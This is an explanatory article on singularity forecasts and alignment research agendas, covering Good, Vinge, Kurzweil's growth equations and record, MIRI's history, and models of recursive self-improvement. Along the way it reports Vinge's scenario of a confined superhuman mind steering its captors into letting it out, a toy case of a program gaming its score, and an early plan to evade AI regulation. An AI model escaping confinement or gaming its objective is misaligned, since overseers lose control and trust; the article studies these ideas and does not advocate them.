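# Alignment research agendas and forecasts of a technological singularity

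## What the two bodies of work are and how they began together

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological change, driven by superhuman intelligence, becomes too fast or too strange for humans to follow or predict. Since the 1960s, mathematicians, novelists and inventors have forecast that machines will bring about such a point, usually within a few decades of when they were writing. The best known of these forecasters, the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, expects it to go well. A second body of work, alignment research, studies how to make the same machines do what people want. Researchers in this field set out their plans in research agendas, and most think people will have to work for a good outcome.

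Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans at most intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or humanity intend, including in situations its training did not cover. A research agenda is a group's published statement of which problems it will work on, how it will work on them, and why solving them would help. Singularity optimism is the view that a singularity is likely within decades and will turn out well by default or with modest care.

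Suppose a telephone company wants satisfied customers, so it trains a program to run its complaints desk and scores it by how few complaints remain open each evening. Marking every complaint as settled would raise the score faster than fixing faults, and training that rewards only the score will favour the shortcut. The program is misaligned because the objective it does well at differs from the one the company meant, though it is neither malicious nor broken. A manager would notice within a week and change the scoring. Alignment researchers worry about systems so capable that nobody would notice the problem in time, or be able to fix it once they did.

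### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

In 1951 Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, predicted that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and would at some stage take control. Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012) places this passage near the start of its timeline of such ideas. The statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to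 keep it under control".

Many later readers never saw that condition. A Gizmodo essay about Good's paper remarked that quotations of the paragraph almost always leave it out, and organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, a web page of excerpts, cuts the sentence short just before it. Without the condition, Good seems simply enthusiastic. The paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early, and he thought it more likely than not that someone would do so before the end of the twentieth century. But he had already written in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959) that the explosion might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". The condition is also odd, because it relies on the machine to explain how people should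 control it. Decades later, alignment researchers took up a version of that idea as a research programme.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer at San Diego State University, attached the word "singularity" to the idea. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, Vinge (1993) acknowledged that the mathematician John von Neumann had used the word in the 1950s, but thought he had meant ordinary progress going ever faster. For Vinge, the essential thing was intellect greater than human, which he thought might arise in four ways: computers might become superhumanly intelligent, large networks and their users might together become so, people might become superhuman by joining closely with their computers, or biologists might improve the brain. The first three depend largely on hardware, which had improved steadily for decades,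 so he inferred that the singularity would come within thirty years. He said he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030.

Animals adapt only about as fast as natural selection works, while humans can try things out in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued by analogy that minds that could run such simulations far faster would surpass humans roughly as humans surpass the lower animals. Their inventions would include still more intelligent minds, each created on a shorter timescale than the last. He allowed that none of this might happen. If single neurons compute far more than most people believed, the hardware of 1992 might have been ten orders of magnitude short of a brain, and progress could level off before closing that gap. But he thought a singularity would come if it was possible at all, because every advance in automation gives an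 economic or military advantage, and a country that bans one lets somebody else get it first.

Vinge then responded to the engineer Eric Drexler, who had argued that people could confine superhuman machines, or bind them with rules, and use their results safely. Vinge asked his readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly, so that a year for the prisoner is about half a minute for the captors. He thought the prisoner, given some years, would surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally open the door. He also argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than rivals without them, so competition would favour the dangerous machines. He tested neither claim, but alignment researchers went on to study recognisably the same questions.

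He judged the new era too different from the present to count as simply good or evil. He named the physical extinction of humanity as one possibility and doubted that it was the most frightening. He also described a best case in which humans become their own successors and live as long as they like. He had hoped to find that amplifying human intelligence was clearly safer than building AI, but admitted that he had not, partly because humans have an evolved tendency toward deadly competition that a newly built mind might lack.

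The hopeful version that most people know came from Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Bostrom (2009) summarised Kurzweil as arguing from exponential trends in several high-tech fields that a singularity would come before the middle of the century. Kurzweil named the year 2045, and he expected people to merge with their machines and so share in the gain. Vinge had described science-fiction writers running into "an opaque wall across the future", but Kurzweil projected trends past that point and gave dates for his predictions.

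### Three claims under one name

By 2007 the word "singularity" covered so many ideas that Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a largely self-educated AI theorist and co-founder of the Singularity Institute, tried to sort them. He distinguished three schools and gave each a modest core claim and a more ambitious strong claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates, according to Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|---|
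| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the future will bring more change than people's linear intuitions suggest | Change follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so forecasters can date new technologies, AI included, with fair precision | Kurzweil, John Smart, perhaps Alvin Toffler |
| Event horizon | Minds smarter than human will make a future that differs in kind from the past | Predicting a superhuman mind takes an equal mind, so the future after its creation is absolutely unpredictable | Vinge |
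| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can make themselves smarter still, which closes a feedback loop | Each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, and the process reaches superintelligence before it meets physical limits | Good, Yudkowsky |

Yudkowsky holds that the core claims support one another, but none of them entails the others. Human researchers could keep technology accelerating for a century without any superhuman mind, which is roughly what Vinge thought von Neumann meant. A single superhuman mind would make the future hard to foresee even if it never improved itself. And a feedback loop could begin after decades of stagnation.

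The strong claims contradict each other. Yudkowsky's example was a forecaster who extends Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what the world will be like in 2099. That forecaster contradicts the event horizon, because he claims to know what minds greater than his own will do. He also contradicts the intelligence explosion, in which progress after that point runs at the speed of transistors and outpaces the old curve.

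The scheme works better for classifying arguments than people. It places Vinge in the event horizon school, yet his essay bases its date on a trend in computer hardware and its account of the runaway on a feedback loop. Yudkowsky's own institute did not keep to one school either. In 2004 it explained the word "singularity" on its website by comparison with the centre of a black hole, where physicists' models break down, which is the event horizon argument. Nova (2004), in *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute*, copied the passage on to his blog.

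Separating the claims still matters, because alignment research is possible only if the strong form of the event horizon is false. If nobody could foresee anything about a superhuman mind, nobody could design one to be safe or have grounds for expecting it to be kind. Yudkowsky illustrated the claim with Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, saying that one would have to play as well as Deep Blue to know where it would move. But a weak player who cannot name Deep Blue's next move can still predict with some confidence that it will win. Alignment researchers need this kind of prediction, about the results a system will steer towards, and often don't need to know the steps.

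### The Singularity Institute changes its mind

Documents from the time show that the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence shifted from accelerating AI to concentrating on its risks more slowly and less neatly than the usual short history suggests. Wikipedia's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives that history, in which Yudkowsky founded the institute in 2000 to accelerate AI and it has concentrated on the risks since 2005.

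Yudkowsky began as an extreme optimist. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, he describes how he reasoned in 1997. If life has a meaning, he thought, humans had failed to find it in 2,500 years of philosophy, and a superintelligence would do better. If life has no meaning, building a superintelligence is no worse than doing anything else. He concluded that people should build one either way, and quickly, because weapons made with nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) might otherwise destroy humanity first. He later came to think he had been wrong to assume that a logic able to compel any mind is the same thing as what humans mean by "right".

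In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) proposed building a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a human and redesign itself until it was more intelligent. He set a target of 2010, and preferably 2005, but said these were deadlines for staying ahead of nanotechnology, not the most likely dates. He proposed that a nonprofit institute raise the money, and said its supporters should be ready to oppose attempts to regulate AI development and to evade the rules if those attempts succeeded.

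Yudkowsky founded that institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The timeline also quotes the mission from the institute's early tax filings: "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Yudkowsky used "Friendly" to mean benevolent by design, so almost from the beginning the institute was concerned with the machine's goals as well as with building it. When the institute gained charitable status in 2001, Yudkowsky's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* listed work on "goal architectures for benevolence" and stated the long-term purpose as to "directly implement" the Singularity. In June of that year he published *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a long design study that opens with the question of whether an artificial mind would act in ways "safe or uncaring, helpful or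 hostile", which is now called the question of alignment.

Over the next few years, Yudkowsky came to think that things could go wrong more easily than he had assumed. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* dates this change to late 2002, when he looked back at his 1997 proposals and saw how dangerous they had been. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a later paper by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues at the institute, described the institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. Wikipedia's date of 2005 is therefore defensible for the organisation, but its founder had changed his mind earlier.

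The institute changed its name later still, for more ordinary reasons. In January 2013 MIRI (2013) announced that the Singularity Institute was now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The month before, Singularity University, a teaching organisation that Kurzweil had helped to found, had acquired the institute's annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and the two bodies had agreed that the institute would take a new name to avoid confusion. Researchers had also told the staff that they might feel awkward working somewhere whose name sounded narrow or partisan. The staff said that the new name suited their shift towards technical research, but that their mission was unchanged. The renaming is therefore poor evidence of a change of heart about superintelligence, which had happened about ten years earlier. It does show that the word "Singularity" had become a nuisance. Yudkowsky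 complained on his website that it had picked up unsavoury connotations, and that the kind of Singularity he worked on had little to do with Moore's Law. The journalist John Horgan admitted in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* that he had gone into a 2008 interview with Yudkowsky wrongly believing him to be a disciple of Kurzweil.

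Yudkowsky's position is now far from his earlier plan to evade regulators. The Wikipedia biography *Eliezer Yudkowsky* records his call for a moratorium on advanced AI, enforced by air strikes on rogue data centres if necessary, and his September 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

### Forecasts and agendas

A singularity forecast is a claim about what will happen and when, and events can refute it. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century, and none appeared. A research agenda consists of problems and reasons for working on them. Researchers can be right about the problems even if the machines arrive fifty years late, and they can fail completely even if all of Kurzweil's dates prove correct. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) made both kinds of statement in one chapter. They forecast a substantial chance of human-level AI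 before 2100 and a good chance that vastly superhuman AI would follow. Their third claim is conditional: an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one would bring enormous benefit.

A hopeful forecast is logically compatible with an alignment agenda, since someone may expect a good singularity because she expects alignment researchers to succeed. The researchers disagree with forecasters who expect a good outcome by default. If those forecasters are right, much of the agenda is wasted effort, and any delay for its sake loses the good the machines would have done in the meantime, including the lives they would have saved. If they are wrong, their confidence discourages the work that a good outcome depends on.

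An agenda that needs thirty years of mathematics is also of little use to anyone who believes a forecast of ten years. Forecasts can change the dates they predict, because people act on them. Yudkowsky called his 2000 plan an "interventionist timeline". He picked 2010 because he feared that another technology would arrive first, and then began working to make AI come sooner.

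## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil forecasts human-level AI by 2029 and a singularity around 2045. He bases both dates on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the claim that information technologies improve exponentially because each generation helps to build the next. Engineers design chips on computers, for instance, so better chips make it easier to design still better ones.

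Kurzweil (2001) claimed in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000, would occur in the twenty-first century. He thought the rate doubled every decade. If the first decade runs at twice the 2000 rate, the second at four times and the tenth at 1,024 times, the total is 20,460 years. But he gave no unit of progress, and he judged the rate from how often a basic new method replaces an old one. His forecast for computing is firmer because people can count calculations and dollars.

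### The equations

In Kurzweil's model, V is the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys, and W is the world's accumulated knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge (V = c₁W) and that people add to knowledge at a rate proportional to computing power (dW/dt = c₂V). Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W. Knowledge therefore grows at a rate proportional to how much already exists, so both knowledge and computing power follow ordinary exponential growth, doubling at fixed intervals.

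The model's prediction depends mostly on the second assumption, which implies that computers twice as powerful help engineers learn twice as much in a year, however much they already know. If later discoveries are harder to make than earlier ones, growth will be slower than the model predicts. Kurzweil thought the model was conservative, because independent inventions, such as a better circuit and a better processor design, multiply each other's effects.

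The data he had collected grew faster than an exponential. Kurzweil plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The doubling time had shrunk from three years before 1950 to two years between 1950 and 1966, and to about one year by 2000. To explain this he added a third assumption, that spending on computing, N, also grows exponentially (N = c₃e^(c₄t)). The pace of learning now depends on how many computers people buy as well as on how good each one is, so dW/dt = c₂NV. The solution is a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially:

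W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄) e^(c₄t)]

The 2001 essay has a different solution, whose exponent grows only as the square of time. Kurzweil corrected it in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*. There he also considered equations in which knowledge becomes infinite at a finite date, but set them aside because matter and energy are apparently finite.

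Kurzweil's explanation for the double exponential does not fit his own numbers well. In the curve he fitted to the data, the growth rate rises by about 1.2 per cent a year, and under his model spending on computing should rise at the same rate. He put that spending at about a trillion dollars a year in 2005, which implies that the world spent some $290 billion in 1905, when there was hardly any computing to buy. The curve may still describe the twentieth century well, but it is a fit to past data, and the equations do not explain why it should continue.

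### From computing power to 2029

The fitted curve gives S, the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys:

S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

For the year 2000 this comes to about 2.5 billion. To turn the curve into a date for AI, Kurzweil also needed an estimate of how much a brain computes. In 2001 he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. In 2005 he used 10¹⁶, his estimate for a machine that reproduces what each brain region does without copying every cell. He thought a detailed simulation of every neuron and connection would take about 10¹⁹.

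The table compares Kurzweil's dates with those the same curve gives if his estimate of the brain's computing power is off by a factor of 100. His dates assume 10¹⁶ calculations per second for one brain and 10 billion brains for the human race.

| What the money buys | Kurzweil's date | If a brain needs 100 times more | If a brain needs 100 times less |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human brain for $1,000 | 2023 | 2029 | 2017 |
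| One human brain for one cent | 2037 | 2042 | 2032 |
| The whole human race for $1,000 | 2049 | 2053 | 2044 |

A hundredfold error moves the dates by only four to six years, because a factor of 100 is fewer than seven doublings and each doubling on this curve takes about a year or less. Kurzweil made the same point in 2001, estimating a shift of about six years. The shift is larger if doublings are slower. At the doubling time of about 16 months that Kurzweil gave in his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, a hundredfold error would delay the dates by nearly nine years, and needing the detailed simulation would delay them by more than thirteen.

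Kurzweil accepted in 2001 that matching the brain's computing capacity was necessary but not sufficient for AI, because a machine also needs the right software. He expected researchers to get much of that software by copying the brain. He predicted that exponentially improving scanners would lead to working models of human intelligence in the mid-2020s, and that a machine would be able to pass the Turing test by 2029. For a machine to pass, people must be unable to tell it from a human in a text conversation. Kurzweil first gave the 2029 date in 1999, and he has a bet on it with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, under rules he considers much harder than other versions of the test. In *So what is the singularity?*, Kurzweil (2005) predicted more broadly that machines would match "the range and subtlety of human intelligence" within a quarter century.

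The six years between the hardware in 2023 and the test in 2029 are Kurzweil's judgement of how long the software would take, not the result of an equation.

### What the date 2045 claims

Kurzweil's date of 2045 marks what he called a "profound and disruptive transformation in human capability", but he does not expect anything to become infinite then. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, a reply to the writer Kevin Kelly, Kurzweil (2006) compared the singularity to the event horizon around a black hole, which is difficult to see past from outside.

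In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, Kurzweil wrote that machine intelligence would be billions of times more powerful than biological intelligence before the middle of the century. This estimate seems to come from two of his other figures. He forecast that around 2049, $1,000 would buy as much computing power as the whole human race has, so a trillion dollars, his figure for a year's spending on computing, would buy a billion times as much. In 2024 he wrote that people would augment themselves with "millions of times the computational power that our biology gave us". The earlier figure compares all machines with all people, while the later one compares an enhanced person with an ordinary brain, so the difference doesn't show that he cut his forecast a thousandfold. Both figures also measure computing power, and he has no evidence that a million times the computing power makes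 anyone a million times as intelligent.

Which target he means matters because the price of computing has not fallen as fast as his 2001 curve predicted. Kurzweil reported in 2024 that the computing power a dollar buys, adjusted for inflation, grew about 11,200-fold from 2005 to 2023, equivalent to doubling every 16 months. The 2001 curve predicted growth of about 220,000-fold over the same period. In 2001 he was surprised that his data curved upwards even on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth is a straight line, but in 2024 he described the trend since 1939 as roughly straight.

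If the curve was accurate for 2005, the slower pace delays a brain's worth of computing for $1,000 from 2023 to about 2029. Reaching the whole human race's worth would then take another 33 doublings, or until the early 2070s at 16 months each. A million-fold gain needs only 20 doublings, or about 27 years. Kurzweil's claim that "we have kept on schedule for the Singularity" is roughly defensible for the million-fold target but not for the larger one. Bigger budgets can make up part of the difference, since spending a hundred times as much adds as much computing as nearly nine years of falling prices.

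Kurzweil's equations cover knowledge, money and computing power, but not what the machines will try to do, so someone can accept his whole forecast for computing and still doubt that the outcome will be good. In 2001 he expected that superhuman intelligences would seem to ordinary humans like "transcendent servants", because they would grow out of human civilisation and merge with it. By 2024 he was also writing that human survival would be in question if people failed to meet the challenges along the way.

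### His forecasting record

In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) assessed the 147 predictions for 2009 that he counted in his 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. He combined the first two groups to claim that 86 per cent were correct.

Kurzweil called a prediction "essentially correct" if it had not come true by the end of 2009 but was only a few years off, because the book made its predictions by decade. He also read his own wording generously. He counted his prediction that personal computers would commonly be "embedded in clothing and jewelry" as true because people carried small devices in their pockets and wore music players as pins. He counted three-dimensional chips as common because manufacturers used them for image sensors and some other parts.

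Interpreted this loosely, a prediction can already be true when it is made. In 2005, Kurzweil told an audience that computers would disappear by 2010. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, they had already disappeared by his definition, since many of his listeners may have been carrying smartphones or pocket computers.

For *Assessing Kurzweil*, Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had nine volunteers rate 172 predictions for 2009 from the same book. They used a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. Of their ratings, 42 per cent were true or weakly true and 46 per cent were false or weakly false. In a second group, recruited through a volunteering site called Youtopia, 30 per cent of ratings were true or weakly true and 57 per cent were false or weakly false. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil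 was an acceptable forecaster but very poor at assessing himself. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) later included these predictions as one of five case studies.

In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise for the book's predictions about 2019, with 105 statements and 34 volunteers, 24 of whom rated every statement. The results were much worse. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that 12 per cent of the statements were rated true, 12 per cent weakly true, 10 per cent undecided, 15 per cent weakly false and 52 per cent false. Kurzweil did especially badly on virtual reality. He had expected phone calls to include three-dimensional images so convincing that people could not tell whether the caller was in the room. Two other misses, that most teaching and most meetings would take place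 remotely, looked right within months of the deadline because of the pandemic.

The markers differed partly in how they counted predictions. Kurzweil found 147 predictions for 2009 where Armstrong found 172, and splitting a sentence into separate predictions can change the score. One volunteer marked as false the prediction that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but marked as true its companion, that local roads would still be mostly conventional. The second is hardly a forecast, but it counted as much as the first would have if it had been true. The markers also differed over vague words such as "common" and over how late a prediction could come true and still count. Some volunteers may not have known that a product existed, while Kurzweil may have thought new products were more widespread than they were.

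Neither exercise compared Kurzweil with other forecasters of the 1990s, so the percentages cannot show how skilled he was. Armstrong thought even 30 per cent was much better than chance, but there is no agreed way to calculate how many predictions would come true by chance. Many of the predictions also depend on one another, because several kinds of device improve together when chips get cheaper.

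The 86 per cent figure has circulated without this context. Dan Luu's review of prediction records, *futurist predictions*, quotes the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, who presented the 147 predictions as those Kurzweil had made since the 1990s, although they all come from one book and concern a single year.

A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* observed that Kurzweil tended to overestimate changes in hardware and biology and did much better on software. He had expected carbon nanotubes to be in common use in computer chips by 2019, but chipmakers still relied on silicon in 2020. Speech recognition and machine translation, however, had become everyday tools. The book chapter *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) recalls his claim in 2009 that technology would be able to restore him to a biological age of forty by 2024, which does not seem to have happened. This pattern casts more doubt on his forecast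 of a singularity in 2045 than on his forecast that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029, because the test requires only software, whereas his singularity also requires nanotechnology that connects living brains to computers.

### Objections and replies

In October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves argued that the singularity was not near. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they reasoned that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that to get the software, researchers must understand the brain in detail, duplicate brains, or create something equivalent from scratch. Understanding the brain by 2045 would require science to accelerate massively, but Allen and Greaves expected a "complexity brake" to slow it. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their explanation that the closer researchers look at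 the brain, the more variation they find, so understanding it gets harder as they learn more. This challenges the assumption in Kurzweil's equations that more powerful tools produce proportionally more knowledge.

In *Kurzweil Responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen seemed not to have read *The Singularity Is Near*, since Allen cited only the 2001 essay and did not answer the book's arguments. In the book, Kurzweil argued that the brain is no more complex than what people can already handle. He also reported in 2010 that the resolution of brain scans and the amount of data about the brain were doubling every year. The neuroscientist David Linden replied to this kind of argument that Kurzweil was confusing data with insight, which Linden believed grows only linearly.

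Later events partly support each side. GPT-4 and Gemini, which Kurzweil called encouraging steps towards general intelligence, came from training large neural networks on large amounts of data, without a detailed model of the brain. So Allen and Greaves could be right that neuroscience gets harder, but this need not slow AI much. However, Kurzweil had expected the software to come largely from copying the brain, and these systems came much closer to the from-scratch route on Allen's list.

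Other critics doubt that any exponential lasts. Rabbits in a new habitat, for example, multiply exponentially until they run short of food and space. The forecaster Theodore Modis argued that real growth follows an S-shaped curve, which looks exponential at first and then flattens. The two curves are nearly identical until growth begins to slow, so early data cannot show which one growth is following.

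Kurzweil agreed that every technology follows an S-curve, but argued that a new one takes over as the old one levels off. This had already happened four times in computing, as electromechanical machines gave way in turn to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He expected Moore's Law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of nanotubes, to follow. Nanotubes did not take over, but by his figures the price of computing kept falling at a steady exponential rate. The trend therefore continued even though he was wrong about which technology would sustain it, but the four earlier transitions do not guarantee a fifth. In 2001 he thought physics would not constrain computing before the next century, but by 2010 he calculated that people would reach the physical limits late in this one.

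Kurzweil has also narrowed the law. In 2001 he applied it to "all of technology". After critics raised counterexamples such as razors, which had gone from one blade to four without reaching eight, he replied that the law covers only information technologies, where handling each bit takes vanishingly few resources. The restriction is reasonable, but it makes the law harder to refute, because he can say that any technology that stalls had not yet become an information technology. His predictions about ageing follow from the law only if medicine has become one.

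Kurzweil supports his claim about faster progress with milestones that run from the first cells through the Cambrian explosion, when many animal body plans appeared, to fire, the wheel and the World Wide Web. He chose them in hindsight, and because people know the recent past in more detail, almost any such list will have more entries near the present. For his computing chart he picked 49 "famous" machines, which need not be typical of their time. After publishing the claim, he extended the chart to 2008 in his own review and to 2023 in the sequel. The machines he added did not exist when he made the claim, so he could not have based it on them. These later points support his simpler model, in which computing power doubles at a steady rate, but they show no sign of the second level of growth on which his larger forecasts depend.

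## The intelligence explosion, premise by premise

Kurzweil's price curves come from a century in which people did the research with help from machines, while Good's argument for an intelligence explosion is about what happens once machines do the research themselves. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the same. This becomes an explosion if it compresses years of AI progress into months or less.

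In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) broke Good's argument into steps: people will build AI as intelligent as themselves, that will lead to AI+, which is more intelligent than any human, and AI+ will lead to AI++, which is far more intelligent again. Each step holds only "absent defeaters", meaning if nothing such as a war or a ban prevents it. In a post on the website of the technology-ethics institute IEET, Massimo Pigliucci complained that Chalmers had refused to define these terms when he presented the argument in a talk. The paper does set a threshold for AI++, which must be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

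The last step is an induction. As Prinz (2012) summarised it, if there is AI of degree n, there will eventually be AI of degree n + 1, whatever n is. This is not enough by itself, because the gains might shrink. A system that improves by one unit, then half a unit, then a quarter, and so on, improves for ever but never gains two units in total. Chalmers therefore relied on a "proportionality thesis", that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He thought denying this thesis was perhaps the most promising way to resist the argument. When he answered 26 commentaries in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), he was mildly disappointed that nobody had concentrated on it.

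Economists have since taken up the question. In the terms of their models, the argument needs five premises:

1. AI systems come to do AI research.
2. More research labour yields better AI.
3. Diminishing returns do not cancel the gain.
4. Compute, data and waiting time do not block the process.
5. The process runs long enough to leave humans far behind.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the case for a singularity rests on "undersupported growth assumptions". His objections concern growth, so someone can accept them all and still expect AI to take over most AI research.

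### AI comes to do AI research

Most of the evidence comes from the companies that build AI. Chan, Winter and colleagues collected it in September 2026 in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and employees of two leading AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic reported that AI wrote over 80 per cent of the code it approved in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. It also reported that Claude, its family of models, "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March, meaning that Claude completed the work with only high-level human supervision. The figure for research and development is Anthropic's estimate of its own work, based on ratings made by its own models.

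Anthropic nevertheless found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. The two findings are compatible. If the 26 per cent took no time and everything else took as long as before, the whole would still take 74 per cent of the original time, and the pace would rise by only about a third. AI also speeds up work that people still lead, but the steps it speeds up least increasingly limit the overall pace.

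In 2023 the best AI systems could complete AI research tasks that take an expert seconds, and by 2026 they could complete tasks that take an expert hours or days. One automated pipeline generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference, although workshops can have laxer standards than the main conference. But OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra still fails some of the company's debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve.

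In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026) describes a simple test that an ordinary user could run. He asked an AI system to train a language model from scratch, and it did so from a single prompt. The new model was far weaker than the system that built it, as expected with so little computing power. The test suggests that AI can carry out the steps of building a model, but leaves open whether it can build one better than itself.

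For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Fifteen of them distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Some later evidence points the other way. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison by Anthropic of its models' research decisions with those of human researchers. Its Claude Mythos Preview model did better than the humans 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for models from 2025. But making good decisions within a project is easier than thinking up a new approach, and the interviewees who doubted AI's ideas mostly had new approaches in mind.

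### More research labour yields better AI

If AI can do a researcher's work, a company can run many AI researchers at once. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write). An AI system uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a human researcher a day. At that rate, the computers could do the daily work of about 20 million researchers, whereas the leading companies employ thousands. The estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten either way, and it assumes that expert-level systems will cost about as much to run as present ones.

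Chan and colleagues argue that so much labour would matter because progress would slow dramatically with a tenth as many human researchers. That is probably true, but it does not follow that going from thousands to millions would help in the same proportion. Economists have tested their models of research against growth of only a few per cent a year. A huge number of mediocre researchers might also be unable to replace one brilliant one, in which case the quality of the AI matters more than the number of copies. Chalmers thought quality would matter a lot because, even among humans, modest differences in ability, such as that between Turing and an average person, lead to enormous differences in what they can design.

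Thorstad objects that intelligence has grown much more slowly than the resources put into it. In chess and Go, for example, exponential growth in computing power has brought only roughly linear improvement. But this finding depends on the choice of scale. Programmers usually measure chess strength in Elo points, and the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Elo is logarithmic, so a steady gain in points means that the odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Neither Elo points nor these odds measure how much more AI research a better system can do, which the argument depends on.

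### Diminishing returns do not cancel the gain

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for technological progress that most recent models of AI research adapt. Let A be the quality of AI software, L the amount of research labour and δ a constant. Then

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much research output rises when more researchers work at the same time. Economists usually assume it is 1 or less, because researchers duplicate one another's efforts. With λ = 0.8, doubling the workforce raises its output by 74 per cent instead of 100. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With β = 0.6, doubling the quality of the software makes each further percentage gain about 52 per cent harder.

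With a fixed human workforce, growth in this model gradually slows. But suppose AI supplies all the labour, and software that is twice as efficient allows the same computers to run twice as many AI researchers. L is then proportional to A, and substituting for it gives

dA/dt = kA^p, where p = 1 + λ − β

and k is a constant if the supply of computers is fixed. In the example p is 1.2. When A doubles, the workforce doubles and its output rises 1.74-fold, while ideas become 1.52 times harder to find. The growth rate therefore rises by about 15 per cent, and the next doubling takes 87 per cent as long as the last.

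Growth accelerates when λ is greater than β, which makes p greater than 1. The empirical papers usually report the ratio λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort and write as r. In the example, r is 1.33. Ord uses r for the exponent p, so his r is a different quantity from theirs, but both cross 1 where λ equals β.

The table shows how strongly A's growth depends on the exponent. In each row, A starts growing at a rate of 0.69 a year, which would double it every year if the rate stayed constant. Ten doublings multiply A by 1,024.

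| Exponent p | First three doublings, in years | Time for ten doublings | What happens later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.07, 1.23, 1.42 | 21.6 years | Growth keeps slowing but never stops |
| 1.0 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 10 years | Growth stays exponential |
| 1.2 | 0.93, 0.81, 0.71 | 5.4 years | A becomes infinite after about 7.2 years |

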